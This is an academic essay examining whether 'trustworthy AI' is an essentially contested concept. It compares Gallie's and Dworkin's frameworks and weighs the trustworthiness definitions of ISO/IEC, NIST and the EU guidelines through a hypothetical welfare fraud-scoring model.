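In other disputes the parties only lack evidence. Gallie's example is a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, where both sides know what would settle the matter. Tests can similarly show whether a model for detecting skin cancer performs worse on dark skin, but not whether a model with that fault is trustworthy for patients with light skin.

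Waldron's main case is the fight over Florida's votes in the 2000 US presidential election, in which both sides appealed to the rule of law. James Baker, who spoke for George W. Bush's campaign, said the lawyers must at some point go home for the rule of law to prevail. A newspaper columnist thought the rule of law meant "seeking any court in a storm". Both knew who had sued whom, but they disagreed about whether persistent litigation upholds the rule of law or threatens it. Waldron finds similar disagreements throughout the history of the idea, starting with Aristotle.

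### Objections to Gallie's account

A sceptic could say that the bowling supporters have no real disagreement. One team tries to bowl fast, another tries to bowl straight, both succeed, and their supporters argue only because they use the same word, "champions". Gallie considers this a fair challenge and answers it with the exemplar: the teams are playing one game because they all learned it from the same predecessors. This answer depends heavily on that shared history, and without it the sceptic's objection stands. According to *Essentially contested concepts: Debates and applications*, a later article on Gallie's framework, some critics argue that three of his seven criteria are too narrow.

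In 1972 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described a way to share a concept that depends less on history. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has certain examples in mind, but he wants the children to avoid whatever is in fact unfair. If one of them convinced him that an example was wrong, he would drop it without changing his instruction. He has appealed to the concept of fairness and left them to develop their own conception of it. For Dworkin, a group can share such a concept without a common model to imitate if its members agree on many standard cases of unfairness and test harder cases against them.

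Gallie also expects the objection that he has made reason useless, since arguments that can never end might seem no better than expressions of taste. He replies with the example of a wavering supporter of a team whose style lies between speed and direction. The team that favours speed then plays so well that the supporter sees more clearly what he had always admired in the exemplar, and he changes sides. Other supporters of his old team feel the force of the same performance but stay loyal, and even supporters of teams with very different styles take notice. Evidence can therefore carry some weight with everyone without convincing everyone, and some changes of mind are more reasonable than others. Gallie concedes that only psychology or history may explain why one person was first drawn to speed and another to direction.

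An engineer who equates trustworthiness with average accuracy might undergo a similar conversion after learning that a model misses more cancers on dark skin. Colleagues could agree that the finding is serious and still call it a failure of reliability.

One conception may still be the best. Christine Swanton argued in 1985 that the usual arguments for essential contestedness do not rule this out, and Dworkin expects people to argue that their own conception is the right one. Gallie's paper is compatible with both, at least on a modest reading. He denies that any general principle could decide between the teams, but one team might play best even if nobody could prove it. Traisbach (2021), in *Judicial authority, legitimacy and the (international) rule of law*, says that neither Gallie nor Dworkin sees the contest as something to be "solved". Someone who favours one account of trustworthy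 AI can accept Gallie's analysis and keep defending that account, but cannot expect to find an argument that convinces everyone else.

Waldron complains that writers use Gallie's label too loosely. A search of a legal database found more than forty concepts described as essentially contested, including bankruptcy, boycotts, motherhood and privacy, with more or less cursory references to Gallie. Many of the writers seemed to mean only that people argue about these things a lot. Since arguments can also persist because of money, ignorance or dislike, Barry Clarke proposed checking whether a dispute comes from the concept itself or from some other disagreement between the parties. Even if a concept is essentially contested, that is no reason to abandon it. Waldron (2021), in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*, argues that a history of dispute can enrich the purposes for which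 people use a concept.

In 2016 Deirdre Mulligan, Colin Koopman and Nick Doty gave privacy a more careful treatment. They argued that disputes about privacy are inherent to the concept and useful, because they let it adapt to new technology. They offered questions for analysing a privacy claim, such as what it protects, against whom, and from what harm, instead of a definition. Two people who disagree about a hospital's plan to share patient data can use the questions to find out whether they differ over the harm or over who should prevent it. The same method could work for trustworthy AI, but people arguing about privacy could draw on more than a century of court cases that all sides know, and trustworthy AI has no comparable record.

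### How guidelines and researchers use the word

Testing whether trustworthy AI meets Gallie's conditions requires knowing how people use the term. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) analysed about 100 ethics guidelines from governments, companies and research institutions, collected from five earlier surveys and other sources. Many linked trustworthiness to transparency, others to reliability, safety, accountability, fairness, privacy or human oversight, and a few to economic growth. No single principle appeared in all of them. They also differed over whose trust matters and whether people should trust the system, its developers or someone else. Corporate guidelines tended to emphasise customers' trust. Most of the documents were in English or another language in Latin script, so the full range of uses may be wider.

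In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from two major AI ethics conferences, AIES (*AI, Ethics, and Society*) and FAccT (*Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency*). They searched the full text of papers from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness" and got 241 results. They removed six extended abstracts, every literature review, and any paper that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. They kept the 43 papers that contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of an algorithmic system. Three researchers independently classified a quarter of these papers. Their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.91 after about two months of discussion.

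Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the ways in which these papers understood trustworthiness into seven themes:

- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- the human-like qualities that people perceive in AI
- ethical considerations, including fairness
- effects on society and the role of regulation
- justified reliance on a technically robust system
- definitions taken from older models of trust or from standards bodies

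Mehrotra and colleagues also checked the papers against a list of properties in an international standard. Transparency appeared most often, in 21 of the 43 papers, followed by accountability and explainability with 12 each. Safety and reliability, which an engineer might have expected to lead, appeared in three each. The papers came from a conference with "transparency" in its name, so they are not a neutral sample, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise at the main technical conferences.

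The review found that trustworthiness was measured even less well than it was defined. Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly verify or validate their measures. (The review's discussion section puts the share at "nearly half", which doesn't match its count.) Researchers also tended to conflate trust with trustworthiness. A questionnaire about confidence in a system, or a record of how often people follow its advice, measures whether people trust the system but not whether it is trustworthy.

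Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". Their counts support the weaker claim that researchers use the word in many ways. Papers on certification labels and on people who befriend chatbots fall under different themes because they study different things, and their authors may not disagree. The missing validation also suggests that some of the disorder comes from immature methods, which better research could fix.

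### Testing trustworthy AI against the conditions

"Trustworthy AI" is an evaluative term. Reinhardt found that guidelines almost always treat trust as something good, to be built or increased, and that only a few warn against trusting too much. Engineers sometimes use a more neutral notion. *The trustification of AI* (Bareis 2024) reports that the dominant approach to trustworthy technology equates trustworthiness with reliability, which engineers define as the probability that an item will perform its function under given conditions for a stated time. A neutral sense is hard to maintain because "worthy" is itself evaluative, but the attempt adds a further dispute over whether "trustworthy" refers to an ideal at all, as legal philosophers have disputed about "law".

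Trustworthy AI is also complex, as the seven requirements of the *Ethics Guidelines* show. Gallie also requires that people value the achievement as a whole, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Bareis finds that the ethics literature treats trust as the result of working through a checklist. Someone who sees nothing more in trustworthiness than the ticked items is using the word only as a name for the list. Yet buyers and regulators often want an overall verdict. Mehrotra and colleagues ask developers who calculate a single trustworthiness score to justify how they combined the separate measurements, since there is no fact about how much explainability makes up for a given loss of accuracy.

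The lack of an agreed way to weigh one property against another also allows trustworthy AI to be described in various ways. Some of the variety in the guidelines is harmless, because a document about hospitals and one about trade cover different systems. But Mehrotra and colleagues also find that researchers disagree even about a single system. Some base trustworthiness on understanding how the system works, while others base it on demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system is. Both positions are internally consistent, and each side can accept that the other's property has some value.

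The concept has changed quickly, in ways that would have been hard to predict. The Commission's expert group revised its account between the first draft of its guidelines and the final version. When Mehrotra and colleagues sorted the larger set of 235 papers by topic, they found that explanations and accountability had recently become more common, while ethics and norms had declined. People's one-sided attachments to chatbots are now treated as a matter of trustworthiness, and older models of trust between people in organisations may not cover them.

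Some users of the term meet Gallie's condition that the parties know and understand their rivals, and others do not. Philosophers who write about trustworthy AI do argue against each other's definitions. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, deliberately oppose a rival view when they prefer the term "responsible AI" because "trustworthiness" suggests a measurable property of the technology. There is less sign of this awareness in the guidelines, which Reinhardt found rarely discuss conflicts between the principles they list. A company that publishes such a list, unaware that anyone would order it differently, is not contesting the concept in Gallie's sense. Nor are the philosophers who consider it a category mistake to call a machine trustworthy, because they reject the concept instead of defending a version of it.

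Whether competition improves trustworthy AI is uncertain. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would see lasting critical value in their opponents' views and argue better as a result. There are signs of this, such as the changes the expert group made to its draft after public comment. But competition only helps if the competitors respond to each other, and Mehrotra and colleagues find little integration between technical, psychological and social approaches. They also warn that emphasising compliance can encourage "ethics washing", in which organisations follow the procedures without addressing the reasons for distrust. Gallie accepted that competition might frustrate the activity it was supposed to improve, or that its harms might outweigh its benefits.

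### What the exemplar might be

No AI system serves as an exemplar in the way the admired old team does in Gallie's example. Most people cite the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines*, but these set out requirements and do not describe a system that met them. Metzinger, who helped write them, criticised them and did not accept their authority. Any exemplar would have to come from outside AI.

Gallie requires an exemplar that all the contestants accept, and they disagree about the natural candidate, a trustworthy person. It is the natural candidate because people learned to use the word about each other. Eight of the papers in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues start there, drawing on a 1995 model of trust in organisations that explains trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ryan's case against trusting AI also depends on this exemplar, while Simion and Kelp reject accounts modelled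 on human beings. Engineers who equate trustworthiness with reliability have a different tradition to look to, that of well-built bridges and aircraft.

A trustworthy profession would fit the official lists better than either. Good doctors and auditors are competent, keep records, explain themselves, treat people fairly and answer to someone when things go wrong. These duties closely resemble the requirements in the *Ethics Guidelines*. Professions also show how institutions can make strangers trustworthy to each other, which is roughly what a law on AI is meant to do. But Gallie's exemplar has to be one that the contestants imitate and acknowledge, and none of the seven themes that Mehrotra and colleagues identified is modelled on a profession. The profession therefore works better as a proposal for how people should understand trustworthy AI than as a description of how they came to understand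 it.

The third possibility is that there is no exemplar. Reinhardt observes that the guidelines lump together trust between people, trust in institutions and trust in technology. If each group has a different one of these in mind, they are using one word for different concepts, as Gallie's sceptic described. In that case, a glossary would help more than a theory of contestation.

Trustworthy AI does better on Dworkin's looser test, because people agree about some failures. Few people on any side would call Amazon's experimental hiring tool trustworthy, since it was biased against women. Most would also reject a cancer detector that works badly on dark skin. People explain these verdicts differently. One person says the tool was unreliable for certain groups, another says it was unjust, and a third says the company, not the tool, was untrustworthy. Dworkin would expect this of people who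 share a concept but have rival conceptions of it. It falls short of what Gallie requires, because people can agree on what to avoid without trying to imitate the same achievement.

### An empty signifier, an umbrella term or a boundary object

Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, explain the disagreement without Gallie, using the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe's idea of an "empty signifier". This is a word whose meaning people leave open so that groups with different aims can unite behind it. Environmentalists who want green growth and those who want the economy to shrink can both march for "sustainability" if nobody defines it too closely. Such a coalition still has a leading member, which presents its own interests as everyone's. On this view, "trustworthy AI" was useful because its vagueness allowed lawyers, ethicists and industry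 to come together in 2019.

Stamboliev and Christiaens argue that industry led the coalition, and support this with a close reading of the *Ethics Guidelines* and the expert group's policy recommendations. The texts assume that there will be more AI and treat ethics as a way to limit the damage, like a "fire extinguisher". They discuss tensions between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit. The assessment questions, such as whether "you" assessed the data in "your data sets", can only be addressed to a manager. This is good evidence of how the documents frame the subject but weaker evidence of who controlled the outcome, since the group had no mandate to write binding rules and its questions had to address whoever could change the system. Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge that their reading is partial and that "industry" and "ethics" overlap in practice.

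Stamboliev and Christiaens differ from Gallie most over what changes people's minds. Gallie thinks an argument can give a wavering opponent a good reason to convert. They think ethics and industry have different standards of rationality, so one side prevails through political power rather than deliberation.

Reinhardt gives a less political diagnosis, which is that the guidelines have overloaded "trustworthiness" until it covers everything people consider good. They hold AI to standards of justice, non-discrimination and respect for human rights that societies themselves often fail to meet. They also don't account for conflicts between some of these goods, as when transparency about a person's data reduces that person's privacy. Reinhardt compares the result to a "land of plenty", where everything is available at once, and warns that researchers cannot make practical use of such a buzzword.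 The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar complaint about the rule of law, which he thought people had stretched to cover every political ideal. Waldron answered that the phrase had never had the clear meaning Raz thought it had lost. Trustworthy AI is harder to defend in this way because it is a policy term that became prominent only in 2019, although Gallie did accept art as essentially contested despite its short history as a theoretical concept.

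The most recent and most tolerant diagnosis comes from *The epistemologies of trust* (Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from George Washington University that describes trust as a "boundary object". A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for the groups to work together. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a study of a natural history museum where amateur collectors and professional zoologists used the same specimens for different purposes.

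Broniatowski and colleagues distinguish four worldviews. The technocratic one treats trust as a matter of measurement, the relational one as a social contract, the critical one as a question of power, and the pragmatic one as "pedestrian verification". *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), the Elliott School's announcement of the paper, describes Joubin's relational position as the view that trust is a dynamic between the user and the application and not simply a property of a machine. The four worldviews come from discussions among the heads of institutes at one university, so they are a plausible outline of the debate but not evidence of how many people hold each view.

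Tropmann-Frick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by having specialists from four disciplines write separate accounts of trust. The specialists disagreed but were still able to write the paper together. The computer scientists divided trust into measurable properties but conceded that these capture only part of it. The sociologists described trust as a way of acting without full information. The philosophers preferred to speak of reliable AI and of trust in the people behind it. The lawyers saw trust as a condition for a single European market.

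These diagnoses lead to different expectations about what would happen if someone tried to settle the matter:

| Diagnosis | If an authority fixes one definition | If people drop the word and keep its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially contested concept | Informed people go on disputing it, with good reasons | The dispute about how to rank the parts continues under another name |
| Empty signifier | The coalition weakens, and its strongest member supplies the content | The coalition loses the word that united it |
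| Umbrella term | Researchers gain a usable concept, if the definition is narrow enough | People lose little, and conflicts between the parts become easier to see |
| Boundary object | Each group keeps its own meaning, or cooperation suffers | The groups need another shared term |

The AI Act provides a partial test of whether trustworthy AI is an essentially contested concept. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues point out that in the Act's binding provisions, "trustworthiness" appears explicitly only in Article 1 and in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. The drafters used the word to state aims and encourage good behaviour, but not to impose duties. Bareis argues that without a definition, the official account is slightly circular: AI is trustworthy because the European Union regulates it. The legislators could write the obligations without deciding what the word meant, as one would expect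 if it were an umbrella term or an empty signifier. This is less conclusive against Gallie, because a constitution can also set up elections and courts without defining "democracy", and people still argue about whether the result is democratic.

The diagnoses can also be true together. Politicians have used "democracy" to build coalitions and to praise whatever they liked, and it is still one of Gallie's best examples. But the rival explanations weaken the inference from persistent disagreement to essential contestedness. Clarke's question about the source of a dispute helps here. If a company resists a fairness requirement because compliance is expensive, the dispute is about money, and analysing the concept "trustworthy" would not resolve it.

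### Whether the parts are more contested than the whole

Trustworthy AI does not clearly meet all of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. It is evaluative, complex, variously describable and open to change, and some of its users know of rival uses and argue against them. But it has no exemplar that all sides accept, and there is little evidence yet that competition between uses has improved it. The case for calling it essentially contested is stronger under Dworkin's test, which requires only agreed standard cases. It would be safer to say that people contest trustworthy AI, and that better definitions and evidence would not settle all of the disagreement, than to class it with democracy.

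Fairness is a much stronger example. Gallie discusses it under the name of social justice, which he thinks people understand in two ways: as giving people what they merit, or as sharing out the products of cooperation so that everyone who takes part can live a decent life. He finds both in the New Testament, in the parables of the talents and the vineyard, and in how parents tell children sometimes to show their worth and sometimes to pitch in for the family. An employer who wants a recruitment tool to pick the best-qualified applicants and a campaigner who wants it to open jobs to excluded groups can both appeal to this tradition. Each usually feels some pull from the other's view. Mathematical measures of fairness can also conflict, but people disagreed about fairness long before those measures existed.

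Transparency is less clearly contested, although it is the property that guidelines most often associate with trustworthy AI. Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify who should be able to see what. An auditor may need the training records, a rejected applicant may need the reasons for the decision, and a customer may need to know only that the voice on the telephone is a machine. A developer could meet all of these demands. The remaining dispute is about what transparency is for. Reinhardt notes that, on an influential sociological account, people rely on trust when they cannot fully understand a situation. On that account, complete transparency would make trust unnecessary.

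Accuracy and robustness are even less like Gallie's examples. Engineers disagree about how to test them and how much is enough, but they generally know what kind of evidence would count.

Trustworthy AI is contested partly because its components are. A definition that includes fairness can't be more settled than fairness is, and leaving fairness out means siding with those who think reliability is enough. The ranking of the components is also disputed. Two people could agree on what fairness, transparency and accuracy are and still disagree about whether to trust a model that is accurate and fair but impossible to explain.

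## How standards bodies have defined trustworthiness

Standards bodies have defined trustworthiness even though people still disagree about what it means. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, define it as meeting people's expectations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, lists properties that a trustworthy system has. The EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines* list what people who build and use AI ought to do. A system can do well under one of these definitions and badly under another.

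### Meeting stakeholders' expectations

ISO and IEC work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. In December 2018 a small group within it began looking for a definition of trustworthiness that all its subcommittees could share. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) reports that the group collected contributions and distilled what they had in common. It defined trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This method probably explains why the definition is so abstract, since specialists in cybersecurity, cloud computing and AI have very different systems in mind.

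The definition appears in TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on AI, and in ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 standard on AI terminology. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working document of the AI subcommittee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, reproduces both versions, which are almost identical. Notes under the definition explain that different characteristics matter in different contexts, and that those that apply have to be verified. The notes give twelve examples, including reliability, security and usability, and the words "for instance" show that the list is not exhaustive. According to the notes, products, services, data and organisations can all be trustworthy.

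Under this definition, a machine can be called trustworthy without a category mistake, because anything that people have expectations of can qualify, whether or not it has motives. The definition is close to Gambetta's view of trustworthiness as a high enough probability of performing, but it also requires evidence. TR 24028 defines trust separately, as a person's confidence that a system will behave as intended. This avoids the confusion between being trusted and deserving trust that Mehrotra and colleagues found among researchers.

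ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary known as TS 5723, applies the same definition to information technology in general. It adds accuracy, controllability and robustness to the twelve examples and defines all fifteen. Some of these terms are hard to define in a way that is both true and useful. ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no system could do. TS 5723 changes this to "a variety of circumstances", which is so loose that almost any system would qualify. It also defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour, without specifying what an engineer should measure. A second definition does specify this, describing reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions.

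TS 5723 has not had a second edition. The permanent working group that JTC 1 set up in 2019 now has 124 members from 20 countries. Its main project is ISO/IEC 31303, an overview of trustworthiness and related concepts that will explain the definition the committee settled on seven years ago. The overview became a draft international standard, on which national bodies vote, in 2026. In 2024 the group cancelled a project on a "reference architecture" for trustworthiness to wait for the overview, and in 2026 it set up a subgroup to look for gaps between the vocabularies of its own projects.

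### Properties in the American framework and duties in the European one

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for voluntary use by organisations of any size and in any sector. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) starts, much like ISO's definition, with the idea that trustworthy systems often have to respond to many criteria "of value to interested parties". NIST then names seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. A company that follows the framework therefore has to consider fairness even if none of its customers asked for it.

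The seven requirements of the *Ethics Guidelines* overlap with NIST's list. The expert group derived them from four principles, which Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI*, list as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can find out how and why a system reaches its results. The seven requirements cover:

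- people's freedom to make their own decisions, and their oversight of the system
- safety and robustness, including accuracy, reliability and security
- privacy, along with good data governance
- transparency, including explanations of how the system reaches its results
- fairness, including equal treatment and respect for diversity
- the system's effects on society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

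The expert group addressed these requirements to the people who develop, deploy and use AI, although some sound like properties of the AI itself. Oversight and data governance are things an organisation does, and examining a finished model would not reveal them. Two hospitals could run identical software, but only the one whose doctors review its recommendations would meet the oversight requirement. The group has since disbanded, and the *Guidelines* remain in their 2019 version.

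### What the definitions include and leave out

The table compares the main lists. "Listed" means the document names the property in its main list, and "under" means the property is part of a broader item.

| Property | ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24028 | TS 5723 | NIST framework | EU *Guidelines* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Listed | Listed | Listed | Under robustness |
| Accuracy | Not listed | Listed | Under validity | Under robustness |
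| Safety | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Security | Listed | Listed | Listed | Under robustness |
| Privacy | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Accountability | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Transparency | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Explainability | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Under transparency |
| Human control or oversight | Not listed | Listed as controllability | Not listed | Listed |
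| Fairness | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Effects on society and the environment | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Usability | Listed | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The most important difference is that the ISO lists omit fairness, though the committees had not overlooked it. The AI subcommittee wrote a separate report on bias, and ISO/IEC 22989 defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. This definition is neutral, so a good spam filter counts as biased against spam. TR 24028 had earlier defined bias as "favouritism", which sounds more critical. The newer wording lets engineers measure a difference without deciding whether it is wrong. The subcommittee's working document also has a row for human dignity, but no document had an entry in it.

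ISO's list is open, so leaving fairness off does not exclude it. But someone who wants a supplier to test for fairness has to show that a stakeholder expects it, whereas under the other two definitions a supplier that would rather not test for it has to explain why.

NIST's seven characteristics do not include human oversight. The nearest ISO term, controllability, means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in the system's functioning. A stop button makes a system controllable, but oversight also requires someone to watch the system and know when to press it. Only the European list includes effects on society and the environment, so a model that wastes a lot of electricity could still have every property that NIST and ISO name. None of the lists includes honesty, which O'Neill puts alongside competence and reliability. Transparency covers part of it, but a company can publish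 a great deal and still mislead people.

### Whether the documents rank the properties

ISO and IEC do not rank the characteristics or set a pass mark. ISO/IEC (2020) excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness" from the scope of TR 24028. The definition can help a buyer decide which of two systems is more trustworthy only if one meets an expectation that the other does not.

Under NIST's framework, organisations have to balance the characteristics of trustworthy AI according to how they will use the system, with validity and reliability as the base for the rest. The *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, describes highly secure but unfair systems as undesirable and recommends judging trade-offs in context, with input from a broad set of interested parties. This rules out giving up one property entirely for a large gain in another,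 but most real choices are less extreme.

The European expert group considered its seven requirements equally important. It said that where they conflict, organisations should reason about the trade-off, document it and keep it under review. Unlike NIST, the group also held that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, and that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

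None of these documents assigns weights to the different properties of trustworthiness. Suppose a hospital could replace an explainable model with an opaque one that finds slightly more tumours. The European and American documents describe how to discuss this trade-off, but the hospital still has to decide how many more tumours the opaque model must find to justify losing the explanations.

### A model that scores claimants for fraud

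Suppose a welfare agency buys a model that scores 100,000 benefit claimants for signs of fraud, and suspends payments to the 5,000 with the highest scores while staff investigate. The agency expects the model to log every score, and expects at least 30 per cent of those 5,000 people to be committing fraud, compared with 5 per cent in random checks. An independent laboratory confirms that the model meets both expectations, with a hit rate of exactly 30 per cent. The model has found 1,500 fraudulent claims, but the agency has also stopped the income of 3,500 people who did nothing wrong. Those people expected an explanation and a review of their case by a person before the money stopped, and got neither.

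Whether the model is trustworthy under the ISO definition depends on whose expectations count. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are, so the claimants are stakeholders. If a trustworthy model must meet every stakeholder's expectations, no model that catches fraud can qualify, including this one, because the 1,500 dishonest claimants expected to keep their money. If meeting some stakeholders' expectations is enough, the model qualifies, but so does almost any product with one satisfied customer. A sensible rule would lie between these two, but the definition does not give one.

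"Expectation" can also mean either a prediction or something people feel entitled to. Passengers may expect a train to be late, because it usually is, and still expect the railway to run it on time, because they have paid for that. Claimants who have dealt with the agency for years may predict that it will cut them off without explanation, and in the predictive sense the model and the agency meet their expectations. The definition also sets no minimum for expectations. If the agency had asked for a hit rate of 10 per cent, a much worse model would have met its expectations just as verifiably.

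Expectations can be unjust as well as low. A manager at the agency might expect the model to flag members of an ethnic minority more often than other people with similar records, and a laboratory could verify that it does. Few people would oppose counting only legitimate expectations, but they would disagree about which ones are legitimate. The agency thinks it is entitled to stop payments before the money disappears, and the claimants think they are entitled to a hearing first. Restricting the definition to legitimate expectations would therefore require settling a dispute that its general wording avoided.

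The word "verifiable" narrows the definition further. In TS 5723, it includes being measurable and being demonstrable through objective evidence. This excludes some of what the claimants might want, such as respectful treatment, unless someone finds a way to measure it. It does not exclude their main complaints, since an auditor could easily check whether each person received a letter with reasons, or whether an official opened the file before payments stopped. These expectations are as testable as a hit rate, but nobody wrote them into the specification.

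ISO and IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. TR 24028 summarises these as having built the system right and having built the right system. According to a note in ISO/IEC 22989, verification "only provides assurance that a product conforms to its specification". The laboratory verified the fraud model, but even validation might not help the claimants, because the agency also decides the intended use.

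The definition also doesn't specify who needs the evidence to verify a model. The agency has the logs and a claimant does not, so the agency could verify a model that is completely opaque to the people it scores. TR 24028 defines harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, so a family that misses a month's rent has to argue that this was damage to health or property.

Under the ISO definition, something that meets all expectations but leaves no evidence of doing so is not trustworthy. It would be strange to apply this standard to a friend, because a person who keeps every secret deserves trust even if nobody could ever check. The standard is reasonable for products, though, because regulators and buyers usually have nothing except evidence to go on.

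### The case for an incomplete definition

ISO and IEC could reply that the example is unfair to the definition, which they wrote for other committees to fill in. The working group's terms of reference exclude standards for particular fields, and according to the first note to the definition, different characteristics apply in different sectors. A committee on heart pacemakers would fill it in with safety and reliability, while one on library catalogues might choose privacy and usability, so a list fixed in advance would be wrong for one of them.

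Other standards use incomplete definitions successfully. ISO defines quality as the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements, without saying which requirements. Auditors have worked with this definition for decades because a contract or a product standard specifies the requirements.

The definition also refers to stakeholders, which at least raises the question of whom a system is trustworthy to. Article 1 of the AI Act leaves this out. A full statement about the fraud model might be that it is verifiably good at choosing cases for the agency to investigate, and that nobody has tested it against what claimants expect. This would be accurate and useful to both sides, who could agree on it without agreeing on whether the model is trustworthy overall.

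The defence works if the definition is used only as vocabulary, but not if it is used as a test, because whoever sets the expectations then decides the result. If the buyer sets them, "trustworthy" means little more than that the supplier kept the contract and can prove it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how organisations manage AI, raises a similar problem for European law because it lets organisations set many of their own objectives. A legislature could set the expectations instead, and the AI Act partly does this by requiring oversight, record-keeping and risk management whatever the buyer expects. JTC 21 has also been drafting a trustworthiness framework for Europe.

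### Whether human rights can supply the content

Human rights are the most obvious way to fill in the definition for everyone, since most governments have endorsed them. *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) considers whether they could be the basis of a global standard. The EU's expert group had already based its *Guidelines* on the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Lewis and colleagues, the group concentrated on individual rights and did not refer to the right to solidarity, which protects collective action in the workplace. Drafters therefore have to choose which rights to emphasise even within one legal system.

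The choice is harder worldwide. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, Singapore's delegation criticised the rights in the UN's 1948 declaration as ethnocentric and called for a re-examination. Advocates of what became known as "Asian values" argued that each region should interpret human rights in the light of its own history and culture, without denying that those rights are universal. For them this meant giving more weight to the community, to the duties of social roles, and to economic and social rights rather than civil and political ones. Lewis and colleagues add that African and indigenous traditions, including Ubuntu, also challenge the priority of the individual.

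Much of this dispute is about how to rank rights, just as the dispute over trustworthy AI is about how to rank its components. A society that puts economic and social rights first might object to the fraud model mainly because it can stop a poor family's income. It might also accept close surveillance of claimants to protect a fund that everyone depends on. Both positions appeal to the same rights, so societies that sign the same declaration can still judge the model differently.

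Lewis and colleagues also discuss China's social credit system, which critics consider a threat to individual freedom. The Chinese government stresses its benefits to society, and media have reported public support for it. Lewis and colleagues say it is unclear whether this support reflects a more communitarian outlook or a reluctance to criticise the government. This is also a problem for the ISO definition, because a committee that surveyed stakeholders' expectations might learn only what people felt safe saying.

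Agreement on principles can hide these differences. In 2019 the G20 group of large economies, which includes China and Russia, adopted AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. But the G20 countries only "noted" the section on international cooperation. Lewis and colleagues conclude that differences in values are likely to limit any standard that requires consensus on moral outlook. They suggest starting with the roles that people and organisations have in developing, supplying and using AI, and the points where they need to exchange information. Such a standard could specify what the fraud model's supplier must tell the agency, and what the agency must tell claimants, without deciding whether the suspensions were fair.

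Lewis and colleagues' argument is stronger against a complete global ranking of rights than against a global minimum. Most states have accepted treaties against racial discrimination, so a standard could exclude the manager's expectation about ethnic minorities without favouring one region's philosophy. Worldwide agreement on whether payments may stop before a hearing would be much harder to reach.

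### The American dispute over the NIST framework

A definition can also lose its political support within a single country. On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework, the plan's tasks for NIST include removing references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Some of the affected text is easy to identify, such as the passage where NIST tells organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage the risks of AI. It concerns the staff who do this work, and NIST could delete it without changing the seven characteristics. It is less clear whether the text on fairness is affected. The notice does not mention fairness, but the framework's summary describes responsible AI as "equitable" and says that uncontrolled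 systems can worsen "inequitable" outcomes. If NIST counts these words as references to equity, it will have to rewrite much of what the framework says about fairness, even if "fair" stays on the list.

NIST has been slow to make the changes, at least in public. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, the 2023 text was still online with its seven characteristics, under a notice that a revision was in progress. NIST has meanwhile continued to build on that text. In April 2026 it announced a guide to using the framework for critical infrastructure, which will use the characteristics "as defined in the NIST AI RMF". *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the guide in a two-page note. The note does not mention fairness or privacy, and its eight examples feature fail-safe controllers, protection against hostile inputs and systems that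 degrade gracefully. This is weak evidence of where the revision is heading, because a system that keeps a power grid stable does not usually sort people into groups.

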